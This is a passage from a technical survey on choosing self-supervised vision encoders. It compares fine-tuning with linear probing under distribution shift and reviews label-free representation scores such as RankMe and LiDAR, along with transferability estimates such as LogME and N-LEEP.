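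The experiments used encoders pretrained with MoCo v2, CLIP, or a contrastive method for satellite images related to MoCo v2. The models were trained on one distribution and tested on another without retraining the head. Except in the last row, the table gives accuracy in per cent on the shifted data.

| Shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a close repeat of it (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
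| CIFAR-10 to similar photographs from another dataset (STL) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17: new kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet: sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW: North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average on unshifted test data | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

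The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, losing only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which are both close repeats of the original data. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the average gap. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also less accurate than the linear probe on unshifted sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so part of the 24-point gap there comes from fine-tuning going badly on a fairly small training set. The ImageNet results come from CLIP, which learned from captions. LP-FT matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten shifts, however, so the case for it doesn't depend on these three.

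Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. Fine-tuning with early stopping still did worse than the probe, even when they used the shifted test data to choose when to stop (61.3% on average, against 67.1%). On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the two-number example the feature's response to $x_2$ doesn't change at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features about 20 times less. This is good evidence that a better initial head protects the features, but the evidence that uneven movement causes the errors is weaker.

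Later work supports linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) more than the feature-distortion explanation for it. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) argues that fine-tuning also suffers from a preference for the simplest features that fit the training data. Its modified versions of LP-FT, which make the probing stage harder, distorted the features about as much as plain LP-FT, so reduced distortion cannot explain any further gain. Plain LP-FT was still difficult to beat on Living-17. LP-FT is less reliable when labels are scarce. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole vision transformer on limited data often lowers accuracy noticeably, even after a probe.

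Another option is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, as WiSE-FT does. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), plain fine-tuning of a large CLIP model on ImageNet reached 84.7% accuracy on ordinary images and an average of 65.2% on the shifted sets. WiSE-FT reached 86.1% and 75.8%, and the paper's own method reached 86.5% and 76.0%. CLIP can classify images from their category names before any fine-tuning, so it starts with a usable classification head. A purely self-supervised encoder would first need a linear probe, and these results don't show how much averaging would help it.

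### Whether cheap tests predict expensive ones

Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of compute. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, asked which test gives the same ranking with less compute. They tested 26 self-supervised models on ImageNet, all pretrained on that dataset with a ResNet-50 or a base-size vision transformer, using nearest neighbours, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on 1%, 10% and all of the labels. They then ranked the models on eleven other datasets, using each dataset's own labels to train or fine-tune. Their "out-of-domain" results are therefore about reusing models on new data with new labels, whereas Kumar and colleagues applied an already trained classifier to shifted data.

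On average, the ImageNet linear probe best predicted how models ranked on other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.85, and nearest neighbours were almost as good at 0.84. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels best predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on a new dataset. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet was a worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 for datasets with new categories and 0.61 for ImageNet's categories in new styles. Marks and colleagues suggest that the 10% test predicts better partly because it involves about as many training steps as fine-tuning on a typical small dataset. Several models with nearly equal fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet differed a lot after fine-tuning on other datasets.

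These correlations are probably somewhat higher than they would be in practice, because the set includes two architectures and a general difference between them would raise the correlation on every dataset. The ranking would probably be less reliable for choosing among vision transformers of one size.

Normalising the features, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made a large difference for SimSiam and MaskFeat, a masked model, and almost none for DINO. With normalisation, the linear and nearest-neighbour rankings on ImageNet agreed almost perfectly (0.99). A normalisation layer before the classifier also helped MaskFeat during fine-tuning, mainly when training was short.

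Marks and colleagues attribute the gap between probing and fine-tuning mostly to the architecture rather than the objective. When they switched DINO and MoCo v3 from a ResNet to a transformer, fine-tuned accuracy rose relative to linear-probe accuracy. Architecture therefore contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also varies between models with the same architecture. In the first table above, DINO and MAE both use base-size transformers, yet fine-tuning adds 5.5 points to DINO's linear-probe accuracy and 15.9 to MAE's.

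### Choosing by labels and size of shift

The evidence supports the following order. The boundaries between label counts are rough, because they come mostly from ImageNet.

1. Run the encoder once over the labelled images and save its output from several layers, both class and patch tokens. Normalise the features, then compare nearest neighbours and linear probes. This is cheap enough to do for every candidate.

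2. With fewer than about ten labels per class, keep the encoder frozen and prefer a joint-embedding model or a contrastively tuned MAE. An attentive probe has many more parameters than a linear one and may overfit.

3. With roughly ten to a hundred labels per class, compare an attentive probe, LoRA and LP-FT on held-out data. Earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning beat a linear probe on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class, but those tests had no shift.

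4. With more labels and little shift, use LP-FT. Masked models are then full competitors.

5. If the shift is large, compare LP-FT with a frozen probe on labelled images from the shifted data. Accuracy on the original data can point the wrong way. On FMoW, ordinary fine-tuning was the best of the three methods in North America (56.5%) and the worst in Africa and Europe. If there are enough shifted labels to train on, retrain the head on them as well. If there are none, LP-FT is a reasonable default for a strong encoder and a reasonably large training set, and a frozen probe is safer when the training set is small.

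## Estimating transfer without labels

Nearest neighbours and linear probes take the least compute of the tests covered so far, but they still need some labels. Without labels, an engineer can run each encoder on unlabelled images and compute a score from its representations, often within minutes. Most of these scores measure how many directions the representations use, on the theory that an encoder that uses only a few has lost too much information. They are fairly good at identifying a failed run among several runs of one method, but much less reliable for choosing among different pretrained models.

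### Dimensional collapse

In dimensional collapse, unlike complete collapse, the vectors still differ from image to image, but they all lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the vectors have entries. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) showed that this happens in contrastive learning even though the method avoids complete collapse. It attributed the problem to strong augmentation and to the tendency of training itself to settle on low-rank solutions. A probe can't recover differences between images along the lost directions.

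According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the representations of joint-embedding methods collapse to different degrees after the projector but show no such collapse before it. This matters because the first of these scores used the projector's output, and the projector is often missing from released models.

### RankMe

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, put the projector's outputs for $N$ images into a matrix with one row per image. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

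$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

If four directions have a share of 0.25 each, the entropy is $\log 4$ and RankMe is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and RankMe is about 2.6. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

RankMe relies on the fact that a linear probe's predictions can't have a much higher rank than its input, so a low-rank input limits how well the probe can fit the labels. This limit applies only to training accuracy and disappears once the rank exceeds the number of classes. To extend the argument to transfer, Garrido and colleagues also need probes not to overfit, better projector outputs to go with better encoder outputs, and a higher rank on the pretraining images to go with a higher rank on the target images. They checked all three conditions. The ranks on pretraining and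 target images had correlations above 0.99, although the relationship was less clean for a set of car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

The RankMe tests covered 110 models from five joint-embedding methods (SimCLR, VICReg, DINO and two variants) and no masked models. Choosing each training setting by the highest RankMe instead of by ImageNet's labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. A second test used models pretrained on photographs of species. When the weight of VICReg's covariance penalty was varied, the model with the highest RankMe had 36.9% accuracy on those species, and the best model had 37.0%. When SimCLR's temperature was varied, the corresponding accuracies were 27.1% and 28.6%.

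RankMe needs no training and takes a couple of minutes on about 25,600 images. Garrido and colleagues recommend it only for comparing runs of a single method, because performance depends on more than rank.

### α-ReQ

α-ReQ looks at the shape of the spectrum instead of its effective size. It assumes that the variance along the $i$-th strongest direction falls as a power of $i$, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and estimates $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to the logarithms. At $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. At $\alpha = 0$ all directions have the same variance, and at $\alpha = 2$ the tenth has a hundredth. The best value is supposed to be near 1, an idea that rests partly on a theorem about linear networks with power-law spectra. The computation costs about as much as RankMe.

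α-ReQ's weak point is its power law, which Garrido and colleagues found doesn't fit projector outputs. When they used α-ReQ to choose VICReg's learning rate, the chosen model had 36.2% ImageNet accuracy, measured after the projector, while the model chosen with RankMe matched the best at 59.7%. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested α-ReQ on encoder outputs, where the estimate of $\alpha$ changes with the part of the spectrum used for the fit. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy should rise as $\alpha$ rises towards 1, but it tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places365.

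### LiDAR

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, tried to count only the directions that help with the pretraining task. They treat each unlabelled image as its own class, make several views of it and compute two covariance matrices. $\Sigma_b$ describes how the average vectors of different images differ. $\Sigma_w$ describes how the views of one image scatter around their average. LiDAR applies RankMe's entropy formula to the eigenvalues of

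$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Suppose two directions carry a signal, with variance 4 between images and 1 between views of the same image. A third direction contains only noise that is new in every view, with variance 4. The total variances are 5, 5 and 4, so RankMe is 3.0. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 4, 4 and 0, so its value is 2. Thilak and colleagues prove that appending independent noise to the vectors raises LiDAR by at most a negligible amount. But if the third direction held a background that appears in every view, with variance 4 between images and 1 between views, LiDAR would be 3. Like the joint-embedding loss, LiDAR can't distinguish such a background from the signal.

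The table shows how closely each score's ranking of models matches their ranking by ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, measured by Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The middle column is for RankMe computed on augmented images.

| Method | RankMe | RankMe, augmented | LiDAR |
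|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, all settings varied at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec (masked latent prediction) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| DINO | 0.63 | – | 0.72 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR beats plain RankMe in every row, although RankMe with the right augmentations achieves much of the gain on I-JEPA. The I-JEPA and data2vec rows pool checkpoints from throughout training. Accuracy and LiDAR both tend to rise during a run, so some of their agreement may reflect the difference between early and late checkpoints.

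A metric with a high $\tau$ doesn't always select a good model. In the random I-JEPA search, augmented RankMe had the highest $\tau$, but selecting by it gave a model with 53.4% accuracy. Selecting by LiDAR gave 61.2%, or 66.9% when LiDAR was computed from the slowly moving target encoder. The best model in the search reached 69.0%.

On five other datasets, including satellite images and food, the LiDAR picks from this search averaged 76.2% and 77.3%, compared with 74.9% for the model with the best ImageNet accuracy and 73.2% for RankMe's pick. At least in this search, LiDAR could therefore be a better way to choose a model for a new dataset than ImageNet labels. Thilak and colleagues and Garrido and colleagues both call their other datasets out-of-distribution, but they trained a new probe on each one, so their results show how well the models transfer to new tasks, not how robust an existing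 classifier is.

LiDAR takes longer to compute than RankMe because it uses extra views of each image. For I-JEPA, Thilak and colleagues used 50 views of each of 1,000 images, which took 97 seconds on one GPU, compared with 11 seconds for RankMe's 10,000 images. The score also depends on how a method makes its views, so it is hard to compare across methods. For VICReg, LiDAR tracked accuracy when computed on the encoder's output but could correlate negatively with it when computed on the projector's output.

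### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola proposed a pair of scores in 2020 to explain contrastive learning. After scaling all representations to unit length, they measure

$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{uniformity} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one image, and $x$ and $y$ come from independent images. Lower is better for both. A collapsed encoder has a perfect alignment of 0 but the worst possible uniformity, also 0. An encoder that scatters views at random over a high-dimensional sphere has a uniformity close to −4, but an alignment of about 2. Good representations need low values of both, and InfoNCE rewards both.

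Using alignment to estimate transfer assumes that the augmentations change only what the later task ignores. If they change something the task depends on, an encoder can score better by discarding that information. Alignment needs only two views per image, but uniformity compares pairs of images, which takes a lot of computation for large collections unless it is done in batches.

According to Arputharaj and colleagues, Wang and Isola found that uniformity agreed strongly with downstream performance. They tested a close relative, Self-Cluster, which needs no views. If $m$ is the average squared cosine similarity between different images and $d$ is the length of the vectors, then

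$$\text{Self-Cluster} = \frac{m - 1/d}{1 - 1/d}$$

It is 1 for a collapsed encoder and about 0 for vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

### The scores on 260 models

Arputharaj and colleagues computed seven label-free scores for 260 vision models and compared them with the accuracy of a linear classifier on each dataset. The table shows rank correlations for the 32 purely self-supervised models. NE-Sum is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction where it is largest. If a score is useful, its correlation with accuracy should be strongly positive for RankMe and NE-Sum and strongly negative for the other two scores in the table.

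| Dataset | RankMe | NE-Sum | Self-Cluster | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.66 | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.73 | −0.46 |
| Food-101 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.18 | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.62 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 0.28 |

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the representations lie. The estimate uses each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the second neighbour is always 10% farther than the first, the estimate is $1/\ln 1.1 \approx 10.5$, and at 5% it is about 20. Representations can have both low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank, because a curved line can wind through many directions but needs only one coordinate. Better models tended to have a low intrinsic dimension,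 and this was the most consistent predictor across all 260 models.

RankMe, by contrast, predicted these models' transfer poorly on everything except the satellite images, where Self-Cluster and intrinsic dimension failed. The score that works best for objects may therefore not work for images that look unlike ordinary photographs. The exact ranking of the scores is also uncertain because the comparison covered only 32 models.

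Architecture also complicates the use of RankMe. Within one architecture family, RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset, but most of these models were supervised. Model size may explain much of this correlation, since larger networks often output vectors with more dimensions, which allow a higher RankMe. Among ResNets on CIFAR-100, dividing RankMe by the number of dimensions changed the correlation from 0.84 to −0.42. For RegNets, another convolutional family, it changed from 0.90 to −0.54.

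All of this concerns classification and, for transformers, only the class token. MAE's loss doesn't act directly on that token, so a score computed from the token may describe MAE poorly. Such a score could also miss a decline in the patch tokens like the one during DINOv3's long training. Garrido and colleagues did test object detection, after fine-tuning. The VICReg and SimCLR models that RankMe picked scored 79.7 and 81.0 in average precision, against 79.7 and 81.8 for the best models. That is encouraging, but the ImageNet-selected models were only 1.5 points behind in one case and equal in the other.

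### When rank rises and the encoder gets worse

Higher rank doesn't guarantee better transfer, since adding random numbers to every representation also raises the rank. Thilak and colleagues point out that a linear map can also change the spectrum arbitrarily. For example, rescaling the directions to equal variance maximizes RankMe but adds no information, and a linear probe with enough labels could undo it. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as only a necessary condition, and their best VICReg model for classifying cars didn't have the highest rank.

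*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) found that label-free signals can improve during training while the encoder gets worse. A simulator drew sparse images from three known numbers, so the experiment could measure exactly how well a linear readout recovered them from the frozen encoder at each checkpoint. The two training views shared all three numbers and differed only in random graininess. In nine of ten LeJEPA runs, readout quality rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Over the same period, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

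Kakati followed eleven label-free signals, including LiDAR, α-ReQ and intrinsic dimension. Eight of them gave the declining runs better scores than runs that had not declined, at every checkpoint after the drop. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. The best combination of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm within ten passes of the drop in 9 of 26 cases. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe always gave one at or after the drop. This lowered $R^2$ (the share of variance that the readout explains) by a median of 0.21, the same as taking the last checkpoint.

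The experiment used one image generator and small encoders, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens on photographs. Only three of ten runs declined when Kakati raised the weight of SIGReg, LeJEPA's anti-collapse penalty, to its recommended value, and none of ten MAE runs did. But the experiment does show that a rising score isn't a reason to keep training. It makes sense to save checkpoints during training and to probe several of them as soon as even a small labelled set exists.

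### Whether representations should be isotropic

Representations are isotropic if their variance is the same in every direction, and isotropic representations have the highest possible RankMe. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in the LeJEPA paper that encoders should aim for isotropy because nobody knows the later task in advance. If some directions have little variance, a probe is more biased on tasks that depend on them.

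For example, a regularised linear probe with penalty 0.1 shrinks its weight on a direction of variance $v$ by the factor $v/(v+0.1)$. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the factors are 0.95 and 0.5, so a task that depends on the weak direction loses half its signal. If the encoder is isotropic, with both variances equal to 1, both factors are 0.91. The isotropic encoder is safer if the task could be anything, but slightly worse if the task depends on the strong direction. LeJEPA therefore encourages isotropy with SIGReg, which compares each batch of embeddings with a standard normal distribution along random directions, called slices.

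Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, first argue that SIGReg doesn't achieve its aim. They used gradient descent to look for batches of 256 vectors that satisfied SIGReg while filling only part of a 64-dimensional space. SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. When a batch collapses to 48 dimensions, the variance of its projections differs between slices by only about as much as it would by chance in a batch of 256. Using more slices doesn't help because the chance variation stays the same, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 helps because it cuts the chance variance to a quarter.

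These batches were constructed, but a milder version of the effect occurs in real training. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, another smooth count of the directions in use, for a LeJEPA encoder with 64 outputs. It was 22.6 after 40 passes over the data and 40.0 after 200, well short of 64.

Their second objection is that the isotropic normal distribution is the wrong target, because it makes a vector's length independent of its direction. LeJEPA's agreement term works against this independence. The term is proportional to the sum over images of $\rho^2 D$, where $\rho$ is the length of the image's vectors and $D$ measures how much the directions of its views disagree. The lowest-loss solution therefore gives shorter vectors to images with large disagreement, which tend to be ambiguous. When they enforced the target's distributions of lengths and directions, along with independence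 between the two, accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet was 80.0%, averaged over three runs. It was 81.0% without the independence requirement and 78.9% with SIGReg.

Das and Chaudhari disagree with LeJEPA less than their paper's title suggests. Their penalty, PolarReg, still pushes the directions of the embeddings towards an even spread over the sphere. They prove that a representation meeting its two targets has nearly equal variance in every direction, with each eigenvalue of the covariance within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1. So they reject the independence of length and direction but keep most of what LeJEPA's argument about probes requires. That argument also covers the worst case over all possible tasks, and Das and Chaudhari point out that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances.

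Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, found a different weakness in SIGReg, which is that its gradient vanishes as the vectors collapse, when correction is most needed. VISReg controls the scale of the vectors separately from the shape of their distribution, which it still pushes towards an isotropic normal. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent for base-size transformers pretrained on ImageNet, as reported by Das and Chaudhari.

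| Encoder | Passes over the data | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 100 | 72.1 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 82.9 |
| PolarReg | 100 | 75.5 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 89.0 |
| VISReg | 400 | 75.7 | 57.1 | 64.8 | 88.3 |
| PolarReg | 400 | 76.7 | 57.9 | 68.1 | 92.7 |
| DINO | 400 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 73.9 | 93.6 |
| iBOT | 400 | 79.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 93.6 |

PolarReg clearly improves on LeJEPA with equal training, but DINO and iBOT, which have no such target, transfer better to all three smaller datasets. Wu and colleagues report that VISReg had the best results of any method they compared on out-of-distribution datasets, so the ranking seems to depend on the test's datasets and protocol. On segmentation with a linear head, they found VISReg about level with DINO and behind MoCo v3 and iBOT.

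Because vector length is linked to ambiguity, it can also be used to score single images without labels. With a PolarReg encoder, the probe was right on 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images and on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest vectors. Short vectors also identified galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.95, but missed mild blur and changes in contrast, which the augmentations had trained the encoder to ignore.

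## Estimating transfer from a few labelled target examples

A label-free score is the same whether the next task is naming the animal in a photograph or telling which way it faces, so it can't be used to identify the best encoder for a particular task. With some labelled target images, an engineer can instead measure how well each encoder's frozen features fit the labels. Researchers have proposed many such transferability scores, which need one pass of the images through each encoder and little further computation. The scores ranked models well in the papers that introduced them but did much worse in later tests by other groups, including one on self-supervised models, so they are more useful for shortening a list of candidates than for picking the best one.

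### H-score

The H-score, which Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, measures how much of the features' variation lies between classes:

$$H(f) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathrm{cov}(f(X))^{-1}\ \mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y]\big)\Big)$$

The H-score compares the covariance of the features over all images with the covariance of their class averages. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, with averages of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1 within each class. The class averages have variance 1 and the total variance is 2, so the H-score is 0.5. If the variance within each class falls to 0.25, the score rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8. With several features, using the inverse of the covariance over all images keeps the score from counting the same information twice. The maximum score is one less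 than the number of classes.

Bao and colleagues compared five layers of a supervised ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. As a layer's H-score rose, the loss of a classifier built on it fell almost linearly. They tested no self-supervised models. *PACTran* (2022) objects that the H-score is optimal only for a least-squares loss, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

The H-score can also fail when labels are few. In *LEEP*, Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet's labels and retrained its last layer on 200 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100. The H-score's correlation with accuracy was 0.92 when the tasks used all the available images, but 0.03 when each task had five classes with 50 images each. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.88. The likely cause is that ResNet-18 outputs 512 features, while ResNet-20 outputs 64. With 512 features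 and only 250 images, some combination of features fits any labels exactly, so the H-score is at its maximum for every task.

A base-size vision transformer outputs 768 features, so a plain H-score computed on a few hundred images is unreliable. *Newer is not always better* (2021) proposes correcting it with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix. In the paper's synthetic test, the corrected score stayed close to the true value even with few samples.

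### LEEP and N-LEEP

LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, uses the old classifier's guesses about the new images. Let $\theta(x)_z$ be the probability that the pretrained classifier gives to its own class $z$ for image $x$. Nguyen and colleagues first count how often each target label $y$ goes with each source class, and then measure how well the source classes predict the labels:

$$\hat P(y,z) = \frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\theta(x_i)_z, \qquad \mathrm{LEEP} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_z \frac{\hat P(y_i,z)}{\hat P(z)}\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

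For example, suppose the target classes are lions and buses in equal numbers, and the source classes are cat and truck. If the old classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every lion and 0.1 for every bus, the correct label gets probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ for each image, and LEEP is $\log 0.82 \approx -0.20$. If the classifier instead gives each source class a probability of 0.5 for every image, LEEP is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

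An encoder pretrained with SimCLR or MAE has no source classes, so $\theta(x)_z$ doesn't exist and LEEP can't be computed. Nguyen and colleagues suggested turning the feature vector into probabilities with a softmax, but left that to later work.

*Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced the source classes with clusters. Its score, N-LEEP, first reduces the features of the target images to the directions that hold 80% of the variance. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians with five times as many components as there are target classes, and replaces $\theta(x)_z$ with the probability that an image belongs to component $v$. The rest of the formula stays the same.

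N-LEEP was tested on 16 ResNet-50s. Four were self-supervised, six came from generative models such as variational autoencoders, and the other six were trained with at least some labels. The self-supervised models used older tasks, such as solving jigsaws or predicting rotations, so the test included neither modern contrastive models nor masked ones. Averaged over four target datasets, the Kendall's $\tau$ between N-LEEP's ranking of the models and their ranking after fine-tuning was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for a linear probe trained to convergence. N-LEEP ranked the best model first on three of the four datasets, and the probe did so on two. Among 13 networks with different architectures, $\tau$ fell to 0.51 for N-LEEP and 0.37 for the probe.

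Most of the computation in both N-LEEP and linear probing comes from running the encoder over the images. Counting that step, the converged linear probe took only about 18% more computation than N-LEEP in the test with the 16 ResNet-50s, although Li and colleagues stress how little computation N-LEEP needs.

### LogME

LogME, from You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, works with any encoder and also with numerical targets. It assumes that a linear model with random weights $w$ produced the labels from the features, and computes how probable the actual labels $y$ would then be. Let $F$ hold the features of $n$ images, one row per image. The weights have prior $\mathcal N(0, \alpha^{-1}I)$ and the labels have noise variance $\beta^{-1}$, which gives

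$$p(y\mid F) = \int p(w)\,p(y\mid F,w)\,dw = \mathcal N\big(y;\ 0,\ \alpha^{-1}FF^\top + \beta^{-1}I\big)$$

Statisticians call this quantity the evidence. LogME is its logarithm divided by $n$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen to maximize it. For classification, You and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no target and average the results. The evidence averages over all possible weights, so a good fit that needs one very particular $w$ raises it only slightly. A score based on the best single $w$ would be less useful, because with many features that $w$ can fit almost anything.

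LogME is higher when images with similar features also have similar labels, because the right-hand side of the formula gives images with similar features a high covariance. Suppose two images have labels +1 and −1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both held at 1. An encoder that gives the images features +1 and −1 scores −1.36 per image, and one that gives both of them +1 scores −1.69. These scores are only meaningful relative to other models' scores on the same data. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) gives the example of a LogME of 1 on CIFAR-100, which doesn't by itself show whether transfer will be good.

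In tests of ten supervised networks on nine datasets, the rank correlation between LogME scores and fine-tuned accuracy was at least about 0.5 and mostly 0.7 or 0.8, measured with a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that gives more weight to the top models. Scoring one ResNet-50 took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning it with a full hyperparameter search took about 45 hours.

The LogME paper also tested contrastive models. On aircraft photographs, LogME ranked three versions of MoCo and one SimCLR model in the right order, with scores of 0.934, 0.941, 0.946 and 0.950 for fine-tuned accuracies of 81.7%, 84.2%, 87.0% and 88.1%. It also ranked the three MoCo versions correctly on a regression task with synthetic shapes, even though two of them performed in the opposite order there. Guessing would give a perfect order 4% of the time with four models and 17% with three, so this evidence is encouraging but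 limited, and it includes no masked model.

### A test with contrastive and masked models together

The most relevant benchmark, *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (October 2026), fine-tuned 23 candidate models, including SimCLR, MAE and SimMIM encoders, on 14 tasks and tested whether the scores could have predicted their rankings. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between the predicted and actual rankings. The third column gives the gap in Dice (a measure of overlap, out of 100) between the best of the three top-scored models and the best of all 23.

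| Method | Segmentation, 4 tasks | Loss from a shortlist of 3 | Classification and regression, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | −0.11 | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| H-score | −0.10 | 1.53 | −0.02 |
| GBC | −0.19 | 1.12 | −0.19 |
| N-LEEP | – | – | −0.04 |
| Models that did best on the other tasks | 0.49 | 1.13 | – |
| InsightRank | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

GBC fits a Gaussian to each class's features and measures how much the Gaussians overlap. None of the four general-purpose scores ranked the models better than guessing. Choosing the three models with the best record on other tasks gave a better shortlist than LogME or the H-score did. Three models picked at random would lose 1.75 points on average.

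InsightRank, the benchmark's own method, compares models in pairs, using a different statistic for each kind of pair. For two transformers in a segmentation task, it ranks the one with smaller activations higher. The segmentation result is promising, and the average loss from a shortlist of three was only 0.24 points over all nine segmentation tasks. But two of the four tasks in the table have unresolved annotation problems. On classification and regression, the shortlist never contained the best model, even though all five of those tasks were used to develop the rule.

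The benchmark doesn't break down its results by objective, so it's unclear whether the scores favour contrastive or masked models. There is some reason to be cautious about InsightRank. Among transformers of the same design, pretrained on the same scans, the two masked models had average segmentation ranks of about 7, while SimCLR's was 17. Any statistic that separates masked from contrastive models would therefore look like a good predictor here, but it might fail on a pool with only one kind.

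### Why the best score keeps changing

The poor results on medical scans fit a broader criticism. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran about 715,000 comparisons of five scores. Each comparison used a pool of models, a target dataset and a measure of agreement, and they varied one of these at a time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each score won in two settings. In the first, the models had the same architecture but different training datasets. In the second, they had different architectures and were all trained on ImageNet.

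| Score | Choosing a training dataset, for segmentation | Choosing an architecture, for classification |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56 | 17 |
| H-score | 18 | 3 |
| GBC | 13 | 6 |
| LEEP | 9 | 1 |
| N-LEEP | 4 | 73 |

N-LEEP was the worst score in one setting and the best in the other. Changing only the target dataset changed the ranking of the scores most. In the segmentation setting, rankings of the five scores on two different targets agreed with an average $\tau$ of 0.23, compared with 0.53 after a change of evaluation measure and 0.60 after a change of model pool. Changing the measure could still reverse a conclusion. For architectures, N-LEEP won 91% of comparisons judged by Kendall's $\tau$, but LogME won more often (53% to 30%) when the criterion was the accuracy of the single top-scored model, which is closer to what an engineer needs.

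Agostinelli and colleagues also found a flaw in a popular kind of test, in which a metric ranks many target tasks by how easy they will be for a fixed model. LEEP's original correlations of 0.94 and above came from such a test, with tasks of 2 to 100 classes. In a similar set-up, counting the classes did about as well as LEEP (0.87 against 0.88). With the number of classes held constant, LEEP's agreement fell to 0.42.

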